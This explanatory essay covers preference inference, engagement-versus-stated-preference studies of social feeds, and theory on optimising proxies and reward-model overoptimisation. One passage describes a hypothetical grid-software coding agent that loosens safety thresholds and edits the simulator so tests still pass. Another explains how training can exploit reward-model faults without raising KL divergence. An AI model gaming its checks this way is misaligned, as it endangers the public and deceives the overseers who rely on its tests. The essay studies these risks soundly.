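*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. It describes a person by a reward function $R$, which gives the value to her of each action in each situation, and a planner $D$, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all her skill, biases and lapses. An observer sees only the behaviour $b = D(R)$. For any behaviour $b$ and any reward function $R$, there is a planner for which $D(R) = b$, namely the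 one that ignores $R$ and always produces $b$.

A man who scrolls through a feed until 1 a.m. every night might love the feed and be good at getting what he loves. He might want to sleep but be unable to stop. He might want nothing in particular and scroll by reflex, or he might loathe the feed and always choose what he loathes. All four explanations fit every night of data. Watching him for another year or on other apps wouldn't rule any of them out, because the theorem already assumes the observer knows what he would do in every situation.

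Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when theories fit equally well, fails here too. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. In any reasonable programming language, some of the absurd explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be, such as that the person values doing exactly what he does. Every sensible explanation also has a counterpart of nearly the same length, in which he has the opposite preferences and acts against them. They argue less formally that the sensible explanation is complicated, because it has to specify how strong each of his biases is and when it operates.

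People still judge one another's wishes and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that don't come from observation, which they call normative assumptions. A platform has to make such assumptions too. A rather strong one is that users wanted every minute they spent on the app.

Researchers have looked for weaker assumptions that would be enough. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) first assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This doesn't rule out the mirror image, so they also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows what she wants in some of the tasks and can learn her biases there. For a feed, the second option might mean studying people who opened the app to find a friend's address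 and recording how often they were still there twenty minutes later.

Shah and colleagues tested both approaches on simulated agents with built-in biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence. Learning an agent's biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network that imitated the planning made errors that far outweighed the gain. Better networks may have reduced those errors since 2019, although they would still need the assumptions.

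*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that researchers may also be able to pin down preferences through experiments that change people's circumstances and track how their behaviour changes. It cites a result that observing experts with different planning horizons reveals both what they value and how heavily they discount the future. Such results depend on knowing the general form of the planner. Preferences are harder to infer when people discount the future hyperbolically, giving extra weight to whatever is immediate. According to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), even unlimited data on these people's behaviour leaves their preferences partly undetermined. For example, someone might prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when day 30 arrives. These choices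 conflict, so an observer must decide which one to count.

Ratings do not solve the problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that many reward functions can explain the same set of pairwise comparisons, and concludes that training on preferences is not a welfare analysis unless there is a separate reason to interpret the learned score as welfare. Answering a survey is also behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that question order can change what people say about their own values. Still, it seems reasonable to assume that what people say when asked directly, or arrange for themselves in advance, usually deserves more weight than what they do late at night. The studies below rely on a similar assumption.

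### The Twitter audit

Milli and colleagues compared engagement with stated preference for the same people and the same tweets. Over two weeks in February 2023, they recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each participant, and hid them during collection. The team also retrieved the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the participant followed. It then showed the participant both sets in random order and asked about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The team had pre-registered its hypotheses and analysis plan.

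The chronological tweets were an unusually good comparison. If a user follows angry people, both sets will contain their tweets, so the difference between the sets isolates what the algorithm added. The table gives that difference in standard deviations (SD) of each outcome in the chronological set.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
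| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 | |
| Partisanship | | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about political allies | | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The last row matters most here. Across all tweets, participants slightly preferred those the algorithm had chosen. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the algorithm would be rated above a random chronological one about 52% of the time overall, but only about 45% of the time among political tweets. Yet Twitter's randomised experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it. The extra time is therefore weak evidence that users wanted the tweets they were shown, and for political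 tweets it was misleading.

Milli and colleagues expected the algorithm to leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, reasoning that pleasant feelings bring people back, but readers reported more of all four emotions. A platform can apparently hold attention without making its users feel better, though the increase in happiness is a reason not to say that the algorithm simply makes people miserable.

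The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and people don't normally read tweets by judging twenty in a row. The algorithm also partly influenced the chronological feed, since people tend to follow accounts that it has shown them. Participants answered as soon as they had read each tweet, so their stated preferences may differ from what they would say after reflection. A user who says yes to an infuriating tweet might say no the next morning.

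### Ranking by what users say they want

One remedy is to rank posts by those answers. Milli and colleagues simulated this by selecting the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see from the roughly twenty that participant had judged. The selected tweets contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility, and more happiness, than those chosen by Twitter's own ranking.

Nearly all the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, and nearly all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Readers' feelings about each side were much the same as under Twitter's ranking. A feed built this way could make people more comfortable while showing them less that challenges their beliefs.

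How much that counts against stated preference depends on the platform's aim. A feed of agreeable opinions may be a success if the aim is only to satisfy users' wishes, but it falls short if the platform also cares how well informed they are. The simulation can't show how large the effect would be in practice, because it chose from only twenty tweets per person, about half of them picked for engagement. Users might welcome civil posts from opponents if the pool contained more of them. In a variant, the team broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of those without hostility to the other side. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing users more from their own side, so a modest adjustment may avoid much of the drawback.

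### Paying people to log off

Researchers can also obtain a judgement separate from scrolling by having people live without the feed for a while. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Their subjective wellbeing improved by 0.09 standard deviations. They also knew less about the news, were less politically polarised, and spent more time watching television alone and socialising with friends and family.

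After the experiment, people who had deactivated their accounts used Facebook less and put a lower monetary value on it. Allcott and colleagues suggest that the usual measures may overstate what Facebook is worth to its users. On that reading, people learned something about their own preferences during the month away. But the month away may also have weakened a habit and so changed the preferences themselves. Both explanations fit the data, as we would expect from the theorem.

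A larger pair of experiments before the 2020 election found smaller effects. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) compared people who deactivated for six weeks with people who deactivated for only the first week. The longer deactivation improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by an average of 0.060 SD for Facebook and 0.041 SD for Instagram. On a 0–10 scale with a standard deviation of 2 points, 0.06 SD would be about an eighth of a point. An exploratory analysis suggested that people over 35 accounted for the Facebook effect and women under 25 for the Instagram effect.

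### Letting people set their own limits

Deactivation is a crude test because someone who wants to use a feed less may not want to give it up. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) measured the gap between the time people spend and the time they would choose to spend. They recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

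One randomly chosen group could set a daily time limit for each app. Changes took effect only the next day, and in most cases users could not override a limit once they reached it, so they could commit a day ahead to limiting their use. The experimenters paid nobody to use the limits, yet 78% of the group set limits that constrained their use and kept them through the final weeks. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks, which suggests that they did not want all the time they spent on the apps.

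A second treatment paid people $2.50 for each hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, and was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. The apps are therefore habit-forming, so a lapse today leads to more use later. Allcott and colleagues combined the two results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems account for 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use. Unlike the 22 minutes, which the experiment measured directly, this estimate depends on the model's assumptions about demand and about how quickly habits fade.

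Individuals again vary widely around the average. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), self-control problems add less than ten minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones, while about 40% wanted to cut down by more than a fifth. Session length may be a fair guide to what the 42% want and a poor guide to what the 40% want, but a recommender that counts minutes treats both groups alike.

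People can also use a valuable product more than they want to. The brief estimates that self-control problems cost American social media users about $20 billion a year, and that the benefit to users from individual platforms is between $50 billion and over $300 billion. Paying people to cut down raised an index of wellbeing by only 0.09 SD, mostly through better concentration. Happiness and life satisfaction did not change significantly, and the limits' effect on wellbeing was too small to distinguish from zero. The study took place early in the pandemic and recruited participants through advertisements. Its surveys also guided them through setting limits, which probably increased the effect. However, reweighting the sample to resemble American adults increased the estimated self-control problem.

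### What feeds optimise now

Recommenders have changed since these studies. In January 2026, X (formerly Twitter) published the code for a new one. It still scores posts by a weighted sum of predicted reactions, such as likes, replies, reposts and time spent, with penalties for posts that users are likely to block, mute or report. The penalties cover content that people dislike enough to act against, but not posts that someone reads to the end and then regrets. In the same month, Meta's engineers described a different approach for Facebook's short videos. They survey viewers about how well a video matches their interests, train a model to predict the answers, and use its predictions in ranking. This is closer to asking people what they want, although someone can be interested in celebrity gossip and still wish to see less of it.

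Recent field experiments support parts of the audit. Germain Gauthier and colleagues found that engagement rose when they randomly moved X users from the chronological to the algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023 (*Nature*, 2026). Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to re-rank the X feeds of about 1,250 people before the 2024 presidential election (*Science*, 2025). When they moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes further down, readers' feelings towards the other party warmed by about two points on a 100-point scale. Classifying posts directly can therefore reduce hostility without relying on users to reject attacks on their opponents. Neither result shows whether users, on reflection, prefer the feed they got.

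### Comparing the signal with considered judgement

To check this, a platform should sample users and posts, and collect both the signal and a considered judgement for each pairing. The sample must include posts the recommender would not have chosen, as the audit's did, so that the platform can compare them with the ones it would. The platform should ask again a day or more later, showing users the post and how long they spent on it, and asking whether they want more like it. It should also ask how much time they want to spend in total, and let some of them set limits.

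It can then look for the following patterns, several of which Kleinberg and colleagues derive from their model.

| Comparison | Counts for the signal | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Past changes to the feed | Changes that raised engagement also raised considered ratings | Engagement rose while considered ratings fell |
| Sessions of different lengths | Users rate longer sessions higher | Ratings rise with length at first and then fall |
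| Time wanted and time spent | The two are close | Users regularly stay longer than they wanted |
| Length of visits and number of visitors | Both rise | Visits get longer while fewer people come |
| Optional breaks and limits | Use hardly changes | Many people adopt them and use falls |
| Kinds of post and groups of user | Agreement holds within each | Agreement on average hides a reversal in one |

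The first comparison is the most useful because a recommender changes the feed, and a signal that ranks today's posts correctly may still reward the wrong changes. The results of these comparisons need further thought before they become objectives. For example, unwanted time falls to zero if nobody visits, and when value rises with moreishness, the best feed for the user still includes some unwanted time.

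A general-purpose feed that ranks by engagement alone fails this check. Among political tweets, the relationship between engagement and what users want reverses, and many people will give up money to restrict their own use. More data would not fix this if the goal is to show users what they want on reflection. A recommender that perfectly predicted every reply and every minute of use would still promote an angry tweet to someone who will answer it and wish she hadn't seen it. A site for bicycle repair videos that uses engagement data might well pass if it had no autoplay and its videos were of similar quality. A general feed might pass too if it gave considered ratings enough weight to overrule engagement where the two conflict, and if its ranking matched what users want for heavy users and for politics as well as on average.

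## Find what the proxy leaves out

A signal can be accurate and still cover only part of what matters. Users of the advice chatbot may report truthfully how much calmer they feel after a chat, but a calmness score does not measure whether they are paying their bills or speaking to their brothers. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) presents a model in which such omitted features do not stay roughly the same as the proxy rises.

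### Why omitted features fall to their floor

The model describes the world as a list of features $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$ that people want more of, each with a minimum value $b_i$. True utility $u(s)$ depends on all the features, but the proxy $\hat u(s)$ depends on only some of them. A constraint function $c(s)$, which rises with every feature, represents limits on time, money and attention, and only states with $c(s) \le 0$ are feasible. The system moves between feasible states until the proxy is as high as it can be.

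Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles at such a state, every omitted feature $s_k$ is at its lower bound $b_k$. Suppose one of them were above its bound. The system could lower it slightly, which would free resources without changing the proxy, and then use those resources to increase a feature that the proxy includes. The proxy would rise, so it can't have been at its maximum.

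This proof holds for any search method and any form of true utility. The philosopher Sven Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that it even covers a proxy that shares no features with the target. Suppose a company cares only about friendship but trains a system on the number of messages people send, because the two have been correlated in the past. If both take up a user's time, a system that maximises messages leaves no time for friendship, and the correlation disappears.

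The proof depends on every feature drawing on the same limited resources. If a user's sleep and calm improve together, making her sleep worse frees nothing that could make her calmer, and the proof fails. The theorem also covers only the end point, not how quickly the system gets there or what happens on the way, and it does not establish that the end point is bad.

### Two users of the same chatbot

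An example from Neth shows how much depends on where people start. It has only two features, so let $x$ be how calm a user feels and $y$ how sound her finances are. True utility is $x + y$, both floors are zero, and the feasible states are those with

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20.$$

Each further unit of either feature takes twice as many resources as the last. The best feasible state is $x = y \approx 3.32$, with a utility of about 6.64. The company trains its chatbot on calm alone, so the proxy is $x$.

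The table shows a user who starts at $(3, 3)$, on the assumption that the chatbot uses up spare resources before it takes any from her finances.

| Step | Calm, $x$ | Finances, $y$ | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 3.25 | 3 | 6.25 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 3 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 2.71 | 6.46 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

She gains at first, but by step 4 she is back at her starting point of 6. Her calm then rises by a final quarter-point while her financial health falls by two points, which leaves her at 4.25.

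A user who starts at $(2, 2)$ has more room to improve. Her calm can rise to 4 before her finances suffer, which takes her utility from 4 to 6. If the chatbot keeps optimizing the proxy, she also ends up at 4.25, which is still slightly better than where she started. The same amount of optimization therefore helps a user who was badly served but harms one who was already doing well.

An average can hide this. If 90% of users start at $(2, 2)$ and 10% at $(3, 3)$, average utility rises from 4.2 to 4.25, even though each user in the smaller group loses 1.75 points. If a company launches a product for people in difficulty and then offers it to everyone, its early results will probably be better than its later ones.

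### When is the end point worse than the start?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell answer with a condition called compactness. It requires that for every level of utility $\ell$, the set

$$\{s : c(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ u(s) \ge \ell\}$$

is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, anyone who goes far enough in any direction reaches a state that is either impossible or worse than $\ell$. The set ignores the floors. Compactness tends to hold when each feature brings diminishing benefits or becomes steadily more expensive.

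They prove that compactness is equivalent to a strong kind of fragility. For any proxy, any feature it omits and any level of utility, however low, there is a floor for that feature low enough that maximising the proxy brings utility down to that level or below. In the chatbot example, lowering the floor on finances from 0 to −10, to allow for heavy debt, changes the end point from 4.25 to about −5.7, which leaves both users much worse off than when they started.

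Without compactness, a proxy can be harmless however hard the system optimizes it. Neth gives an example with the constraint $x + y \le 5$, a true utility of $x + 2y$ and a proxy of $y$. Moving a unit from $x$ to $y$ always raises true utility by one, so the state with the highest proxy value is also the best one.

Neth nevertheless argues that compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak, because the theorem establishes harm only if floors are low enough, and they may not be. The user at $(2, 2)$ lives in a world that satisfies compactness, and she still gains. It is also too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a lower limit. Replace $x + y$ with

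$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x+y)}},$$

which ranks all states exactly as before but never falls below zero. The user at $(3, 3)$ suffers the same decline into the same corner, yet compactness no longer holds. A condition that depends on how we number the states, when the states and their ranking are unchanged, has missed the cause of the problem.

Neth proposes two replacements. Let $S$ be the feasible states, with the floors now included, $K$ the omitted features and $s^0$ the starting state. Minimal Balance requires that in every best state, at least one omitted feature is above its floor:

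$$\text{for every } s \in \arg\max_{S} u, \text{ there is a } k \in K \text{ with } s_k > b_k.$$

Maximising the proxy puts all the omitted features at their floors, so it cannot reach a best state. It may still improve on the present. Actual Balance rules that out by requiring some omitted feature $k$ for which

$$s^0_k > b_k, \quad \text{and} \quad u(s) < u(s^0) \ \text{ for every } s \in S \text{ with } s_k = b_k.$$

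If people now have some of this feature, and no amount of anything else would make up for losing it completely, then maximising the proxy eventually leaves them worse off than they are today.

The chatbot example satisfies Minimal Balance for both users. The highest total possible with $y = 0$ is 4.25, so Actual Balance holds for anyone who has some financial health and a total above 4.25. Actual Balance therefore holds for the user at $(3, 3)$ but not for the one at $(2, 2)$.

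Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, since it already specifies that losing the omitted feature would be worse than the status quo. It is still useful because a reviewer can investigate it by asking users whether any increase in calm would make up for financial ruin. The question requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, so Bond and Lang's objection that happiness scales can be stretched doesn't apply to a single person, though it does apply once the company averages over people.

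If we assume a proper scale for utility, we can also estimate how much utility is lost by maximising the proxy. Neth distinguishes the loss relative to the best feasible state, which is about 2.4 for both users, from the change relative to the status quo, which is a loss of 1.75 for one user and a gain of 0.25 for the other. Measuring and pursuing the full target is better than maximising the proxy if doing so reduces utility by less than 2.4 points.

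### Proxies that leave nothing out

A complete list of features is not enough to make a proxy safe. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* considers proxies that give the right value to almost every state of the world. In its example, two trains are approaching a railway junction where an AI system controls two switches. Each switch can send a train straight on or make it turn. Unnecessary turns slow the trains down, and if both trains turn, they crash.

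| Switches | Value to people | Value according to the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is correct about three states out of four, but a system that maximises it will crash the trains. The paper calls a proxy catastrophic if optimising it without limit reduces human value to its lowest possible level. It proves that when people regard no state as perfect, a single error can make a proxy catastrophic. Twenty switches have about a million settings, so a proxy could be right about all but one of them and still be catastrophic. If people regard some states as perfect, a catastrophic proxy must also undervalue all of those, so it needs more errors.

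Wrong weights can have a similar effect. The paper describes a hypothetical restaurant run by an AI system whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Even with accurate data on both, the system may buy the cheapest ingredients and give up satisfaction entirely if its objective puts enough weight on each extra meal. This is an extreme form of the earlier problem with the life-satisfaction question that gave calm three times its proper weight.

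These worst-case results establish that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one, and the paper acknowledges that the proxies in some of its proofs are unnatural. The results also concern unlimited optimisation. A more limited system that tries 100 of the million switch settings at random and picks the one with the highest score would come across the crash only about once in 10,000 decisions. The example does suggest that inspecting the top-scoring setting is an easy precaution, since it would reveal the error immediately, whereas random checks would almost certainly miss it.

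*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* explains why fixing such errors one at a time may not be enough. In its example, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and changes the simulator so the tests still pass. The designers could add those thresholds to the objective once they noticed, but there are too many possible failures to exclude in advance. The paper proves that a safe objective for a sufficiently capable agent would require a prohibitive amount of information from its designers. The proof assumes that the values of different outcomes, or of different clusters of outcomes, are unrelated. Human values have more structure than that. Someone who objects to a blackout in one city will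 object to one in the next, so designers would probably need to provide less information than the proof implies.

### Why a proxy need not turn harmful

In *The reverse Goodhart problem*, Stuart Armstrong distinguishes two claims that people often confuse. The first is that maximising a proxy achieves less than maximising the target itself, which is true almost by definition. The second is that maximising a proxy eventually makes the target fall, and Armstrong argues that whether this happens depends on what the target is.

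Take a proxy $\hat u$ that tracks the target $u$ in ordinary circumstances but ruins it when a system pushes too hard. Now define another possible target,

$$u' = 2\hat u - u.$$

In ordinary circumstances the target $u$ is close to the proxy $\hat u$, so the other target $u'$ is too. Under heavy optimisation, $u$ falls while $u'$ rises even faster than $\hat u$, so the same proxy is disastrous for $u$ but better than expected for $u'$.

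One reader objected that Armstrong had cheated by building the second target out of the proxy. If the proxy is GDP and the target is human flourishing, then the second target, $u'$, is twice GDP minus human flourishing, which nobody wants. Armstrong replied that in this case people expect proxies to fail because of something particular about human values, which needs explaining. The reply seems right, and much of the explanation comes from Neth's balance conditions, under which people want some of each of several different things.

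But they don't always. Suppose an app persuades someone with ten free hours to switch from spending five hours each on two pursuits, $x$ and $y$, to spending all ten on $x$. If her wellbeing is $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$, as it might be for friends and exercise, the switch lowers it from 4.47 to 3.16. If her wellbeing is $x^2 + y^2$, the same switch, made by the same app with the same proxy, raises it from 50 to 100. This might describe two musical instruments, where playing one really well is worth more to her than playing both passably.

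The damage can also be limited if omitted features can only get so bad. Friends telephone whether or not an app encourages it, and some debts can't grow beyond what a bank will lend. Neth notes that a system may have too little control over the world to drive omitted features all the way down, but adds that it would be unwise to count on this. A proxy may also be locally valid, meaning that near the starting point, raising it raises the target too. Calm is a locally valid proxy at $(3, 3)$ because there are spare resources, but it isn't at $(4, 2)$. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the more general point that the effect of optimising a proxy depends on the measure, the choices available and the environment.

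If people do expect a proxy to fail, that expectation is itself evidence about what they value. *All I know is Goodhart*, another post by Armstrong, works this out. Let $w = u - \hat u$ be everything that the proxy misses, $\pi^*$ the policy that maximises the proxy, and $\pi_0$ some default policy, such as leaving the chatbot as it is. To believe that people would be worse off under $\pi^*$ is to believe that $u(\pi_0) > u(\pi^*)$, and therefore that

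$$w(\pi_0) - w(\pi^*) > \hat u(\pi^*) - \hat u(\pi_0) \ge 0.$$

If a policy raises the proxy but leaves users worse off, the hidden loss must be larger than the visible gain. A reviewer who expects a chatbot that raises calm by three points to harm users overall must think that they lose more than three points somewhere else, and can be asked where. Readers of the post doubted that a system could do much with this one piece of information, since it might find a different policy that scores well and harms users in some other way. The information is more useful to a reviewer, who can look for the hidden loss.

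### Changing the proxy, or stopping

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose updating the proxy as circumstances change. They define the sensitivity of a feature as

$$\frac{\partial u / \partial s_i}{\partial c / \partial s_i},$$

which is how much good a small amount of resources does when the system spends it on that feature. At $(3, 3)$ calm and finances have equal sensitivities. At $(4, 2)$ the sensitivity of finances is four times as high, so a company that knew this would stop training on calm and start training on finances.

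They prove that a proxy built from the most sensitive features guarantees improvement for a while, provided that the system never wastes resources and that people can revise the proxy faster than the system changes the world. If the system could waste resources, it could wreck an omitted feature for a tiny gain in the proxy, and only switching it off at once would be guaranteed to avoid a loss. They also show that the process converges on the best feasible state if the proxy always consists of the most and least sensitive features and the system holds all other features constant.

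Neth objects that this requires measurements of every feature and of true utility. If designers had those, they would hardly need a proxy. The objection is decisive for anything nobody can measure, but weaker for things that are merely expensive to measure. Training a chatbot requires scores for a huge number of replies, and no company can check a user's finances after each one. But a company could check the finances of 500 users every three months and use the results to adjust the proxy. It would still have to know which features to check, and holding the others constant would be difficult.

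Neth's own, more modest suggestion is to optimise the proxy, stop when things start getting worse, and look for a better proxy. Developers do something similar within a training run when they stop before the reward model's errors dominate. Neth's method requires knowing only whether true utility is rising or falling, but developers can find out even that too late. Suppose each step in the chatbot table is a quarterly update and the company learns about users' finances and wellbeing six months after each one. The first sign of trouble is the drop from 6.5 to 6.46 at step 3, which is probably too small to detect. The company receives that result only when it releases step 5, when the user's finances are already at their floor.

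The company also has to know why things are getting worse. A recession could damage users' finances while the chatbot was helping them, so the company needs to compare them with similar people who didn't get the update. It's also possible to know that a proxy will eventually fail without knowing when. A reader's comment on *All I know is Goodhart* gives an example in which utility is $x + 2y$, the proxy is $x$, and $x + y$ cannot exceed 20. Starting from $x = 2$ and $y = 10$, utility is 22. It climbs to 30 when $x$ reaches 10, then falls to 20 as further increases in $x$ reduce $y$ to zero. With a limit of 12, the system should not have increased $x$ at all, whereas with no limit it should have kept going indefinitely. Someone who knew that the proxy omitted exactly one feature, and that utility was a weighted sum, still couldn't find the stopping point without knowing the limit.

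### Checking a neighbourhood feed

A reviewer can apply the theory in three steps: list the features that the proxy ignores and that are now in good condition, check whether raising the proxy depletes them, and estimate the loss if they fell to their minimum values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a suitable example, a content recommender with four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. Overall utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community wellbeing is extremely hard to measure, so the designers train only on revenue and engagement quality.

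Suppose a company runs such a feed for neighbours in an old town, where people know each other, and in a new housing estate, where they mostly don't. The starting values are invented.

| | Old town | New estate |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3 | 3 |
| Engagement quality | 4 | 4 |
| Diversity of content | 6 | 2 |
| Community wellbeing | 6 | 2 |
| Total at the start | 19 | 11 |
| Total with the proxy at its maximum | 14.1 | 14.1 |

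To make the list, the company should ask residents what they would miss, including people who rarely post and people who have left. In the old town they might mention notices from small clubs, news of council meetings and the chance to ask a neighbour for help. The list will be incomplete, so the company should also read the posts that its ranking scores highest and note what they lack.

Next it should look for shared resources, such as the limited number of places near the top of a feed and residents' limited time. If a row about parking gets two hundred replies, it pushes the choir's notice down the page and may leave neighbours on worse terms. The proxy is probably reducing the diversity of posts if records of past changes show that the share from small clubs fell whenever engagement rose, but probably isn't if club notices appear on a separate page that the ranking doesn't affect.

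In the old town, revenue and engagement quality can rise by at most 7.1, from 7 to 14.1, while diversity and community wellbeing could fall by 12. In the new estate, the possible gain is the same, but diversity and community wellbeing could fall by only 4. Real features don't share a common scale, so the company would have to ask residents whether they prefer the feed and the town as they are now, or a far more engaging feed with no club notices and neighbours who no longer trust one another. If most of the old town prefers things as they are, Actual Balance probably holds there.

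The company could set its own floors. If it kept diversity and community wellbeing in the old town at 4 or above, maximising the proxy would bring the total to 19.7, compared with 19 now and a possible maximum of 20. It can enforce the floor on diversity by reserving places in the feed for small clubs. It can't protect community wellbeing this way, so it would need a regular survey and a rule that suspends changes to the ranking well before the results fall to the floor. If it can do neither, the proxy fails this check in the old town, even though the new estate would be better off with it.

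## Decide how hard the proxy may be optimised

A proxy with known gaps may be good enough for choosing between two replies but dangerous for choosing among ten thousand. The company behind the advice chatbot therefore needs to decide how hard to optimise the proxy, as well as whether to use it at all. The right limit depends mostly on what kind of errors the proxy makes.

### Selecting on a noisy score

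Suppose the chatbot drafts 1,000 replies to a question and sends the one with the highest predicted rating. If predicted ratings and the real benefit to the user follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5, the winning reply's predicted rating will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above average. Its expected benefit is only half as far above its own average, about 1.6 standard deviations.

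Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. If the score $U$ is the benefit $V$ plus an independent, normally distributed error $X$, and all averages are zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = u \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}.$$

A correlation of 0.5 means that the error has three times the variance of the benefit. On average, a quarter of a reply's raw score is benefit and three quarters is error. The table shows what happens as the company drafts more replies. Its second column uses the formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N sampling, $\log N - (N-1)/N$.

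| Replies drafted, N | KL divergence (nats) | Proxy, SDs above average | Target, SDs above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 3.9 | 1.9 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of drafts benefits users less than the one before, but never leaves them worse off. If every proxy erred in this way, the company could optimise as hard as its budget allowed and would only have to adjust the scores downward.

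### When a few errors are enormous

Bell curves make huge errors extremely rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study what happens when they are less rare. An error $X$ is heavy-tailed if large values die away more slowly than any exponential, so that

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx} P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0.$$

Suppose benefit still follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but large errors follow a power law in which an error twice as big is eight times as rare. Replies that score 10 then have an average benefit of about 0.4, those that score 20 about 0.2, and those that score 40 about 0.1. A very high score is almost always the result of one very large error, so it is hardly any evidence of the reply's benefit. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the benefit's, and the two are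 independent, selecting for ever higher scores eventually returns the expected benefit to its level without selection.

A KL penalty does not prevent a model from exploiting faults in the reward model. If a fault gives one reply in a million a score of 10,000, and training makes such replies occur once in a thousand, the average score rises by about 10 points. The other 999 replies are the same as before, so the KL divergence is only about 0.006 nats, compared with 0.19 for picking the better of two replies. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.0006 points. Kwa and colleagues show that with any heavy-tailed score, the average can rise by an arbitrarily large amount while the divergence stays arbitrarily small.

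If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the benefit, expected benefit instead grows without limit as the company relaxes the penalty, provided that benefit itself has no ceiling. To see which kind of error real reward models make, Kwa and colleagues examined two open models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored tens of thousands of random sequences and 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one set of random sequences was ambiguous. They also searched for inputs with extremely high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that using it for 1% of replies would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

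This is reassuring about those two models, but less so about reward models in general. The search covered a tiny part of more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, and a light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error but doesn't prove it. A company can also rule out heavy tails by using a bounded score, such as a predicted star rating (at most five) or a predicted probability of a heart (at most one). Clipping a score has a drawback when extremes matter, however. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a trading system with a capped reward would ignore huge gains and losses.

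Independence is the more doubtful assumption. In another of their examples, the score measures benefit perfectly for very good and very bad replies, but is noisy for mediocre ones. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of benefit. Yet nearly all the highest scores go to mediocre replies whose errors happen to raise their scores, and the chosen replies stay within one standard deviation of average however hard the company selects. Something similar could happen if users can recognise excellent and terrible advice but tend to overrate bland advice.

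### Curves that rise and then fall

Gao and colleagues measured how a target score changes as a proxy for it is optimised harder. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they replaced the human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and called its score the "gold" score. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised chatbots against the smaller models while tracking the gold score.

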